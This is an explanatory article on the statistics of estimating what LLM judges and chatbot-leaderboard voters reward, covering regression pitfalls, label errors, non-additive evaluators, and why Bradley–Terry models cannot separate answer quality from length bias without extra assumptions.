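Length explains 81% of the variance in the scores, so the fit looks excellent even though length has no effect on them. If the analyst also labels correctness, the weights become 1 for correctness and 0 for length.

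Suppose length and correctness are standardised, with true weights b_L and b_C and correlation r. Regressing the evaluator's score on length alone then gives a slope of b_L + r b_C. The second term is omitted-variable bias, and it can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, an evaluator that adds 1 point for each standard deviation of correctness and subtracts 0.3 for each standard deviation of length penalises length, but if the two attributes correlate at 0.6, the slope for length alone is −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3.

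A longer list reduces this bias only if it contains the missing criterion or good substitutes for it. Suppose the analyst labels length, detail, organisation and politeness but not correctness, and every pair of these five attributes correlates at 0.6, about the average in the consulting benchmark. If the evaluator's scores depend only on correctness, each of the four labelled attributes gets a weight of 0.6 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) = 0.21, and together they explain 51% of the variance in the scores. None of these weights looks suspicious, so the analyst could conclude that the evaluator has four modest criteria when it has a single strong one that is not on the list.

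### Variance inflation

Labelling both correctness and length removes the omitted-variable bias in the example, but the weights may still be very imprecise because the two attributes rarely diverge by much. The variance inflation factor is the amount by which their correlation, r, multiplies the variance of each estimated weight. For two attributes, it equals 1 / (1 − r²). The table assumes 1,000 texts and random noise in the scores with a standard deviation of 1.

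| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.22 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the analyst needs about 50,000 texts to match the precision that 1,000 texts would give for uncorrelated attributes. This loss of precision affects only how credit is divided between the two attributes. With 1,000 texts, the sum of their weights still has a standard error of 0.03, while the difference has one of 0.45. The analyst can therefore tell that the evaluator rewards at least one of the attributes, but not which.

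With more than two attributes, r² becomes the share of an attribute's variance that all the others together can predict. This share can be high even when no single correlation is, so a table of pairwise correlations may not reveal the problem. Suppose relevance, detail and accuracy are uncorrelated, and informativeness is almost exactly their sum, so that the three predict 98% of its variance. Informativeness then correlates with each of them at only 0.57, but its variance inflation factor is 50.

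Having the evaluator score more texts can often overcome variance inflation, but a few hundred long wrong answers and short correct ones can separate length from correctness better than many thousands of ordinary answers.

### Ridge penalties and duplicate attributes

Analysts with long lists of attributes usually add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. For two attributes, they minimise:

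sum of squared errors + λ (b₁² + b₂²)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on squared weights. Suppose that two attributes have identical labels on every text, as length and correctness do when every long answer is correct and every short one is wrong. The errors then depend only on the sum b₁ + b₂, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 fit equally well. Ordinary regression therefore has no unique solution. The penalty creates one by favoring equal weights, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 is smaller than 1² + 0² = 1. Each attribute gets a weight slightly below 0.5 whether the evaluator rewards only correctness, only length or both, and every new sample of such texts gives the same weights.

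The penalty also splits the weight between nearly identical attributes when it is strong relative to the amount of data. If correctness and length correlate at 0.99, only correctness counts, and λ is a tenth of the number of texts, the expected weights are 0.52 for correctness and 0.43 for length. With 1,000 texts, the penalty reduces the standard error from 0.22 to about 0.03, so the weights are far more stable, but they are wrong. If λ stays fixed as the number of texts grows, the weights eventually approach the correct values of 1 and 0, but no amount of data helps when the labels are identical.

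Splitting also makes each weight depend on how many attributes in the list describe the same quality. Suppose an evaluator adds 1 point for correctness and 0.3 for politeness, and the list contains four indistinguishable versions of correctness but one of politeness. Each version of correctness then gets a weight of about 0.25, so politeness ranks first.

### Errors in the labels

Errors in the labels can make the weights wrong, even with a complete list of attributes and unlimited data. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the texts. The rest is noise from the person or model that assigned them. Correctness is harder to label reliably than length, which a program can count.

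Suppose again that only correctness (C) affects the score and that it correlates with length (L) at 0.6. The analyst has exact word counts, but the label for correctness is C* = C + noise, with a reliability of 0.6. Since C has a variance of 1, C* has a variance of 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. The noise is unrelated to length and to the score, so the covariances remain those of true correctness, 0.6 with length and 1 with the score. Least squares requires the errors of the fit to be uncorrelated with each label, which gives two equations, called the normal equations:

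1.67 b_C + 0.6 b_L = 1

0.6 b_C + b_L = 0.6

The solution is b_C = 0.49 and b_L = 0.31. The noisy label misses part of correctness, and length carries some information about the missing part, so length gets a positive weight although the evaluator ignores it. (If the analyst rescales the correctness label to a variance of 1, its weight becomes 0.63 and that of length stays at 0.31.)

The ranking is still right in this case, but a stronger correlation can reverse it. If correctness and length correlate at 0.9 and the label's reliability is 0.8, which many researchers would accept, correctness gets a weight of 0.43 and length 0.51. The regression approaches these weights as the number of texts grows, so two large samples would give nearly the same weights.

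Labelling each text several times helps if the errors are independent. The average of three such labels, each with a reliability of 0.6, has a reliability of 0.82. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the weights then become 0.74 and 0.15. An analyst who knows the reliability can also correct the equations by replacing the inflated variance of 1.67 with 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, which restores the true weights of 1 and 0. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed reliability. If the analyst assumes 0.7 instead of 0.6, the corrected weights are 0.79 and 0.12.

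Neither remedy works against systematic errors. A language model that tends to label longer answers as more correct will make the same mistake each time, so high agreement between its repeated labels would overstate their accuracy.

### The weights in JudgeProfile

Cao and colleagues applied this method to 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and 87 attributes. The attributes included 11 kinds of correctness, such as factual accuracy and logical validity, as well as others related to information, style, manners and reasoning. Each judge compared the two answers on one attribute per call, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million calls. The label was +1 if the judge found more of the attribute in answer A both times, −1 if it found more in answer B both times, and 0 otherwise.

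For each judge, they fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here the ds are the judge's attribute labels, the ws are the weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. The main results cover 19 judges and exclude the two smallest, because those two chose whichever answer came second in about 80% of attribute comparisons.

| Result for the 19 judges | Value |
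|---|---|
| Correlation between weights fitted to two halves of the data | 0.837 to 0.973 |
| Reliability of the weights, estimated from those correlations | 0.911 to 0.986 |
| Accuracy in predicting a judge's own choices | 0.718 to 0.870 (mean 0.822) |
| Mean correlation between the weights of different judges | 0.609 |
| The same correlation in a simulation where all judges share one set of weights | 0.944 |

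The reliability figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between weights from two halves of the data. The formula estimates how reproducible the weights from all the data are. To compare judges, Cao and colleagues divided each judge's weights by their average size. On this scale, the largest mean weights they report are −5.71 for harmfulness, 4.29 for final-answer correctness and 3.20 for strategy quality.

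They call the weights "priorities" and write that larger weights mark more influential attributes. "Influential" suggests that the attributes affect the judgments, but their more careful statements claim less. They say that the weights only describe behavior, and that a good additive fit does not imply that judges combine attributes additively, since a judge may weigh attributes differently for different questions. They also replaced either a judge's attribute labels or its weights with another judge's, and warn that the resulting drops in accuracy do not measure causal contributions.

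The appendix on the fitted weights gives only one sentence to collinearity, the near-redundancy of attributes in a regression. It says that correlated predictors, regularization and differences in how often judges reach a clear verdict on an attribute all affect the coefficients. The appendix reports no variance inflation factors, no correlations among the 87 labels and no test of how the weights change when related attributes are removed. The list contains many related attributes, including depth, explanatory depth, detail level, elaboration and informativeness, as well as verbosity and conciseness. Depth has the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes. Judges may care little about it, or the regression may have assigned its effect to related attributes.

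### Whether reproducible weights are identified

High reliability rules out wide swings in the large weights from variance inflation, because with such swings two halves of the data would not agree so well. But the correlation between halves depends mainly on the largest weights, so it is weaker evidence about the many small ones. It also depends on pooling all 17 sources. When Cao and colleagues fitted weights within each source, the corresponding measure of agreement between halves ranged from 0.19 for a source with 807 pairs to 0.78 for one with 4,000.

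Agreement between halves cannot reveal omitted criteria or label errors. Both halves come from the same collection, lack the same attributes and have labels from the same judge, so any bias appears in both. The ridge penalty is probably a smaller concern. Under the usual software convention, the chosen penalty is weak for 50,000 pairs, so it would matter mainly for near-duplicate attributes and attributes that rarely get a clear label.

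Three results suggest that quite different weights can predict almost equally well. In one of these, the replacement test, replacing every other judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered mean accuracy only from 0.822 to 0.799, although weights from different judges correlate at just 0.609 on average.

They also refitted every judge's weights on shared labels, taking the majority view of all 19 judges on each attribute. Mean accuracy was 0.820, almost the same as before, but several weights changed considerably:

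| Attribute | Mean weight, judge's own labels | Mean weight, shared labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |
| Final-answer correctness | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |

Both fits used the same judges' choices, so the changes in the weights must come from the labels. The two sets of labels may measure slightly different things, and a judge's own view of which answer is correct may predict its choice better than the majority's view does. Predictive accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer one set of weights over the other.

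The third result comes from weights that Cao and colleagues fitted to reference labels, such as human preferences, instead of to the judges' own choices. For four judges, using only six of the 87 attributes reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, but the cosine similarity between the six-attribute and 87-attribute weights was only 0.57 to 0.60. Dropping 81 attributes would lower the similarity somewhat in any case, but the small loss of accuracy shows that the remaining six already carried much of the information in the other 81.

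Label errors are also likely to matter. When two judges both had a clear view, they agreed on which answer was more verbose 93% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 83% of the time. If the criterion is true accuracy, the less reliable accuracy labels would shift weight from accuracy to attributes that accompany it. If the criterion is accuracy as the judge perceives it, the judge's own label may be better than the agreement rate suggests, but it is then unclear whether a weight reflects what the judge values or what it perceives. The labels also omit the size of each difference, so an answer that is slightly longer and one that is five times as long both count as +1. Unlike some comparison models, the regression has no separate quality term for each answer, so the listed attributes can absorb the effects of unlisted qualities.

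The weights are therefore identified only in a limited sense. With unlimited pairs from the same collection and the same labels and penalty, the fit would settle on one set of weights for each judge. These weights are the best additive summary of the judge's choices on those texts. They equal the effects of the attributes only if the list of attributes is complete, the labels are accurate and the attributes contribute additively. Reproducing the weights does not test any of these conditions.

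Comparisons between judges are more reliable. When all judges compare the same pairs and the analyst uses the same labels for all of them, the fitted weights can differ only because the judges' choices do. With shared labels, the mean correlation between judges' weights was 0.575, which supports the conclusion that judges differ systematically, but it is harder to tell how they differ. For example, Gemma-3-27B got a larger weight for empathy than for final-answer correctness. This may reflect a real preference for empathetic answers, but the regression also splits the credit for correctness with ten related attributes and the credit for empathy with warmth and friendliness.

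### Evaluators that do not add up their criteria

Weights can also mislead when the list is complete, the labels are perfect and the scores contain no noise. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies evaluators whose overall score never falls when one of the criteria rises. This rule allows thresholds and interactions. For example, a reviewer may value novelty only in sound papers. Proposition 4.3 of the paper states that, with two criteria of two levels each, a linear regression gives the larger weight to the criterion that matters less for some evaluators and some samples. The regression can also give unequal weights when the evaluator treats the two criteria identically.

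For example, a hypothetical evaluator gives 1 point to a long correct answer, 0.2 to a short correct answer, and 0 to a wrong answer.

| Answers | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 40 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 20 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and long | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 35 | 0 |

Correctness affects this evaluator's scores more than length does, because a correct answer without length earns 0.2 points, while a long but incorrect answer earns none. Averaged over all 100 answers, the isolated effect of correctness is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the isolated effect of length is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.48. A linear regression with an intercept reverses the order, with weights of 0.41 for correctness and 0.60 for length.

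The cause is the unequal sizes of the two mixed groups. The 20 correct but short answers score badly, which lowers the weight on correctness. The wrong but long answers score even worse, but there are only five of them, so they do less to lower the weight on length. If the correct but short answers scored 0 instead of 0.2, the evaluator would treat the two criteria identically, and the regression would still give length 0.75 and correctness 0.26.

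Kitch and Shah apply their result to a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, which used regression weights to compare how experts with different backgrounds value the novelty and feasibility of proposed solutions. They show that an unbalanced sample could in principle have produced the reported difference or reversed the true one, but they do not show that this happened.

The effects in the example are identifiable, because all four combinations occur and the scores have no noise. The analyst could read both effects from the table, or add a term for answers that are both correct and long. The failure comes entirely from the assumption that the contributions are additive. With 87 attributes the repair is much harder, since any of 3,741 pairs might interact, as might groups of three or more. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some evaluators of this kind, even models with interactions and flexible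 curves for each criterion have an error that no amount of data removes.

Their own method replaces the linear equation with any function that never decreases when a criterion's score rises. It penalises the function's distance from a linear one, with the strength of the penalty chosen using held-out data. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews with six criteria, this reduced their estimate of the avoidable error by as much as 69% compared with linear regression. But rating predictions improved only modestly relative to the noise in the data, so a linear model can predict well and still describe the evaluator poorly.

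The method is less suited to a long list of attributes. Its guarantee requires a form of overlap in which every combination of criteria has some chance of occurring. The guaranteed error also shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), ignoring logarithmic terms, where N is the number of evaluations and d the number of criteria. Halving it takes about 4 times as much data with two criteria, 64 times with six, and 2⁸⁷ times with 87. An evaluator may also give lower scores to answers that are too long or too polite, which would violate the assumption that a higher level of a criterion never lowers the score.

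### Screening attributes before using them

An analyst can try to remove unreliable attributes before fitting any weights. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) combines such a screen with a method for discovering the attributes. A language model compares pairs of texts and identifies the features on which they differ and which text has more of each. Another language-model call merges different names for the same feature. A statistical model then estimates a score for every text on every feature, using the probability that the language model mentions the feature, which rises with the difference between the texts, and the probability that it picks a particular text as having more of that feature.

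Two diagnostics screen the features. The condition number describes how evenly the comparisons determine different texts' scores on a feature. A very large number means that some differences between texts are barely determined, for instance because few comparisons connect one group of texts to the rest. The reliability coefficient estimates how much of the spread in a feature's scores comes from real differences rather than estimation noise. The final fit includes only the features that pass both thresholds.

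The reliability screen removes attributes whose scores are mostly noise, but neither screen tests whether two attributes can be told apart. Each feature contributes to the statistical model separately, apart from a shared allowance for the order in which the texts appear. If the language model gave the same verdicts on length and correctness in every comparison, both features would have the same condition number and the same reliability, so both would pass or both would fail. A regression of an evaluator's scores on the two features could not then separate their effects, however precisely the method had estimated each feature.

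Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 synthetic cover letters for a security engineering job at Google. They planted 18 attributes, including years of experience, education, the prestige of former employers and particular programming skills. Sixteen of these were targets, and the method found them all. One of the other two, overall skill coverage, was left out as redundant because it combined the individual skills. The researchers made the attributes nearly uncorrelated and limited their correlation with length, so that each could be recovered separately. The letters are therefore a clear test of whether the method can find attributes, but not of whether it can separate attributes that usually occur together.

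## Separating quality from presentation in pairwise comparisons

Any criterion missing from an analyst's list of attributes can distort the weights on the listed ones. When a judge compares answers in pairs, the analyst can try to avoid this by replacing the list of quality criteria with a separate quality term for each answer, a number set freely to best explain how often that answer wins. The analyst then adds a term for length or formatting and interprets its coefficient as the judge's bias. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that no number of comparisons can determine that coefficient.

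### The Bradley–Terry model with an attribute term

The method extends a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Each item has a quality θ, and the chance that item a beats item b depends only on the difference between their qualities:

P(a beats b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two items of equal quality each win half the time. A quality gap of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every quality doesn't change these chances, so analysts set the constant by convention, for example by making the average quality zero.

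To allow for bias, Xu and colleagues model the chance that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b, shown second:

P(judge prefers a) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here x encodes an attribute of the answer, such as 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short. The coefficient c is the judge's preference for that attribute, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Including such terms is current practice. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing average win rates with a Bradley–Terry model that has terms for position, relative verbosity and each judge's tendency to favor particular models, including itself.

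### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from length

Take any number d, add d times the attribute to each answer's quality, and subtract d from the coefficient. The expression inside σ becomes:

(θ_a + d·x_a) − (θ_b + d·x_b) + (c − d)(x_a − x_b) + κ
= θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

The terms containing d cancel, so every choice probability stays the same. Since d can be any number, even unlimited comparisons cannot narrow down the value of c.

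Suppose that a judge with no position preference chooses a long answer over a short one 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Quality gap | Preference for length (c) | Sum | Long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer is better | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| The judge likes length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| The long answer is worse, but the judge likes length a lot | −1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

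Adding more answers does not separate quality from the effect of length, c. When the judge compares two long answers or two short ones, length cancels and the result depends only on their qualities. The analyst can therefore rank the long answers among themselves and the short ones among themselves. But every comparison between a long and a short answer depends on both the quality gap and c, so the analyst cannot tell how much better or worse the long answers are as a group.

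Pairwise comparisons identify each answer's apparent quality, φ = θ + c·x, up to an additive constant, where θ is the answer's quality and c·x is the effect of its presentation. They also identify the order effect, κ, because the analyst can show the same pair in both orders.

This problem is more severe than a strong correlation between length and correctness. A regression on labelled attributes can separate those two if the data include enough long wrong answers and short correct ones. With free quality terms, the comparisons alone are not enough to identify such answers, however many there are.

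Statisticians have long known that a separate free term for each unit absorbs the effect of anything that never varies within the unit, and Xu and colleagues do not claim this mathematics as new. They object that people who correct language-model judges report c as if they had measured it. Statistical work on the same kind of model adds the missing assumption. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, impose identifiability conditions on the parameters, while *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) assumes that the quality terms are sparse, meaning that most items have no quality beyond what their attributes explain.

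The affinity terms in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* need an extra condition because raising a model's ability by some amount and lowering every judge's affinity for it by the same amount does not change any probability. The analyst can, for example, require the judges' affinities for each model to average zero.

### What the prior supplies

Software still returns a value for c if the analyst gives the parameters a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing any data. Xu and colleagues use normal priors centered on zero, with variance 1/λ for each quality and τ² for c. These work like the ridge penalty on regression weights. Among all the combinations that explain the comparisons equally well, the fit selects the one with the smallest value of:

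(λ/2) Σ θ_i² + c² / (2τ²)

If the comparisons have determined the apparent qualities of N answers, the solution (Equation 3 of the paper) is:

ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

For the two answers in the table, the researchers' usual settings of λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1 give ĉ = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The fit attributes 0.83 of the gap to the judge's preference for length and 0.17 to quality. Setting 1/τ² to 10 instead changes these figures to 0.05 and 0.95. Both fits predict that the long answer wins 73% of the time. Estimating τ from the comparisons only replaces one arbitrary division with another.

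With many answers, 1/τ² hardly matters, and ĉ is close to Cov(φ, x) / Var(x), the slope from regressing apparent quality on the attribute. Since φ = θ + c·x, that slope equals:

c + Cov(θ, x) / Var(x)

The second term is omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if quality and the attribute are uncorrelated across the answers, so using the prior amounts to assuming they are uncorrelated.

Suppose Evaluator A, which rewards only correctness, compares the 100 answers from the earlier example in pairs, and a correct answer has a quality 1 higher than a wrong one. Quality and length are correlated in this example: 80% of the long answers are correct, compared with 20% of the short ones. The true c is 0, but the formula gives 0.60. The correction then subtracts 0.60 from every long answer, as the analyst who had recorded only length did.

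### Flat likelihoods and the effect of the correction

Xu and colleagues checked the result on real judges by computing a profile likelihood. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted all the other parameters each time, and recorded how well the best fit explained the judge's choices. If the comparisons contain information about c, the fit gets worse as c moves away from its best value. They measured this change in nats, the unit of natural log-likelihood.

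They did this for 48 pools of answers, using four judges and between 16 and 80 answers per pool. Moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the fit by 0.0000 nats in every pool. The largest pools, with 6,320 comparisons each, contained no more information about c than the smallest, with 240. The algebra guarantees this outcome for any judge, so the experiment confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence. It does show that unrestricted access to a judge helps little when the analyst keeps asking about the same texts.

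The correction can still improve a ranking when its assumption happens to be true. The main benchmark used pools of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the answers, the researchers added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to every statement. They kept the correlation between quality and these added clauses below 0.12. Fifteen judges then compared the answers, and the researchers measured the share of the five best answers that appeared in the top five of the fitted ranking.

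| Judge | Pools | Best answers found without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The correction raised the figure by 20 to 32 percentage points for five inexpensive judges, although only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant on their own. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five best answers without the correction, some of them in only one or two pools. For the five inexpensive judges, regressing the uncorrected qualities on length and keeping the residuals worked as well as the full model (85% for both), as expected from the formula for ĉ.

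In simulations, the researchers increased the correlation between quality and the attribute. The benefit of the correction fell steadily and eventually became a loss. The crossing point was 0.50 in their baseline setting but ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 as they changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Value | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for the attribute (c) | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 0.60 |
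| Number of answers in the pool | 15 | 0.22 |
| | 60 | 0.52 |

Correcting a strong bias helps more, so the ranking can still improve even if the correction removes more of the real quality. An analyst cannot use these figures as a threshold, because the comparisons don't show the correlation with true quality. That correlation could easily be too high, as the average of about 0.60 in the consulting benchmark suggests.

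Correcting for length reduced the share of top items found from 52% to 43% on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and from 58% to 52% on Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4. Longer texts tend to rank higher in both collections. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 may have favored answers for their length.

The paper's abstract contrasts these losses with a gain on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts. In one subset, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, agreement with the verdicts rose from 58% to 86%. But Xu and colleagues fitted the correction behind this gain to the human verdicts themselves. The gain therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was misleading on those pairs. It does not test the correction that relies on a prior.

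### Elaboration and obvious filler

The attribute in the model also has to be the one the judge responds to. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of answers containing the same statements. It preferred the elaborated answer in 100% of the pairs that differed in elaboration, and the answer with markdown formatting in 100% of those that differed in format. But it penalised answers lengthened with obvious filler.

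Both elaboration and filler add words, so a coefficient for word count would combine a judge's reward for elaboration with its penalty for filler. The coefficient would depend on how much of the extra length in the collection was filler, and it could be near zero even if the judge responded strongly to both. Xu and colleagues therefore used a yes-or-no label for elaboration in their benchmark. They interpret verbosity bias as a preference for apparent substance, which also fits Hu and colleagues' experiment with tripled answers.

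### Testing the correction with a few trusted labels

Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a gate that uses a small number of trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction at all:

1. Select some pairs of answers and obtain a trusted verdict on which answer in each is better, from people or from a stronger judge.
2. Fit the judge's comparisons twice, with and without the attribute term.
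3. Count how often each fitted ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts.
4. Apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees at least as often as the uncorrected one.

The gate was tested on pools where elaboration was unrelated to quality and on pools where it accompanied quality. Repeated draws of different pairs gave 6,000 decisions for each number of labels. The gate wrongly applied the correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more. With only 60 pools, however, the true share of pools with such an error could still be as high as 6%.

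Where the correction would have helped, the gate applied it only 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, the gated ranking found 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Those 40 labels cost about $0.14 from a strong judge, ten times as much as the inexpensive judge's comparisons for one pool. Analysts can reuse the gate's decision for other pools if the relation between elaboration and quality stays the same.

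The gate tests whether a particular correction improves agreement with the labels. It does not identify c, because the size of the correction still comes from the prior. The labels must be free of the bias being corrected. If the stronger judge is also biased toward elaboration, its labels will agree better with the uncorrected ranking, and the gate will leave the bias in place. An analyst with trusted quality ratings for every answer could substitute them for the free quality terms and estimate c directly. *Play Favorites* does roughly this with human reference scores, and fits a separate length term for each judge.

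### Rendering the same content twice

The other remedy, paired rendering, does identify c from the judge's choices. It requires new texts:

1. Choose a set of contents. Xu and colleagues again used lists of six true or false statements.
2. Write each content in a terse version and a verbose version. Their verbose version added an empty elaborating clause to every statement.
3. Have the judge compare all the resulting texts in both orders, including the two versions of each content.
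4. Fit the model with one quality term for each content, shared by its two versions.

When the judge compares two versions of the same content, their qualities cancel. The chance that it prefers the version shown first is then σ(c + κ) if the verbose one comes first and σ(−c + κ) if the terse one does. Suppose the verbose version wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. In the second case, the terse version, shown first, wins 40%. Inverting σ gives:

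c + κ = 1.39

−c + κ = −0.41

The solution is c = 0.90 and κ = 0.49. If this judge's apparent gap between the two answers were 1, the analyst could attribute 0.90 of it to length and 0.10 to quality.

The earlier cancellation no longer works because adding d·x to quality would make the verbose version's quality d higher than the terse version's. The two must be equal under the model, so d must be 0. In principle, one piece of content in two versions is enough to identify c if the judge's preference is the same for all answers. Using more pieces of content makes the estimate more precise.

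Xu and colleagues analysed the same 48 pools both ways, so the amount of data was identical:

| Contents in each pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fit, separate quality for each text (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Change in fit, shared quality for both versions (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

With shared qualities, the analyst can estimate c without a prior, but using one can still distort the estimate in a finite sample. With 40 contents, a weak prior on quality shifted the estimate by 0.09 on average, the researchers' usual prior by 0.30, and a strong prior by 0.66. This distortion shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, unlike the earlier dependence on the prior.

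The method assumes that both versions have the same quality, instead of assuming that quality and length are uncorrelated. This is plausible when the added clauses are deliberately empty. If an added clause explains something, c includes the value of the explanation. The estimate still measures how the added clause affects the judge, but calling that effect bias requires a separate argument. With ordinary answers, someone also has to produce the second version, and a language model asked to shorten a text may change more than its length.

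The model also assumes that c is the same in every comparison. Two versions of one answer differ in little except elaboration, so a judge comparing them may give elaboration more weight than it would if the answers also differed in accuracy. An analyst can partly check the assumption by estimating c with and without the comparisons between versions of the same answer and seeing whether the estimates agree.

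### One quality term for each model

Leaderboards that rank chatbots use a similar equation, but with one quality term per model instead of one per answer. A model's answers vary in length, so its quality term cannot completely account for the effect of length. If a model tends to win with its longer answers and lose with its shorter ones, the length coefficient can explain the pattern, but a single quality term cannot. Identification fails only if the difference in length between models never varies, for example if one model's answers are always exactly 100 words longer than the other's.

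Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares a model's answer to each instruction with the answer of a fixed baseline model. They fit:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ·tanh(standardised length difference) + instruction term)

In this equation, φ is the model's length coefficient, and the tanh function limits the influence of very large length differences. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. After the equation is fitted, setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

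The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When the researchers told one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters may also prefer longer answers, so this agreement does not prove that the correction isolates quality.

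Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for its human votes in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The length term is the difference in length divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

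Such corrections are now common. Arena's *sentiment control* extends the method to the emotional tone of answers, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking method that includes style control. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots, applies style control by default.

### When a model's longer answers are also its better ones

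The length coefficient can be estimated, but it may not measure only the effect of length, because a single quality term for each model leaves out differences in quality among that model's answers. If a model's longer answers are also better, the coefficient includes part of the reward for quality. Interpreting it as the effect of length therefore requires assuming that quality and length are uncorrelated among each model's answers. The prior supplied the same assumption for individual answers.

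For example, suppose a judge ignores length and prefers a model's answer to the baseline's 80% of the time if that answer is correct and 20% if it is wrong. The model gives 50 long answers, of which 40 are correct, and 50 short ones, of which 10 are correct. The short answers are as long as the baseline's.

| Model's answers | Correct | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 68% |
| Short | 20% | 32% |
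| All | 50% | 50% |

A fit with only a model term and a length term gives length a coefficient of 1.5, even though length doesn't affect the judge. Setting the length term to zero then lowers the model's adjusted win rate from 50% to 32%, which is the win rate of its short, mostly wrong answers. Adding an instruction term helps if the same instructions are hard for all models, but not if this model is accurate on different subjects from the others.

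Dubois and colleagues found that someone could exploit a regression that corrects win rates for length. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full answers won and the truncated ones lost, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness. The win rate was 3.7% before the length correction and 25.9% after it. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, because the regression then attributed more of the losses to the model. The result therefore depends partly on an assumption about the coefficient.

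Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in ordinary answers, where length and substantive quality may be positively correlated. Their example is step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,113 human votes on 116 models to examine how much these choices matter. They controlled for other formatting, length and language. Without model terms, a difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, which fell to 11.0% when they added the model terms. These terms account for differences between models that use a lot of bold text and those that use little, but not for a model using more bold text in its better answers. On the slightly smaller set of votes with all measurements, the full correction moved 36 models by at least ten ranks.

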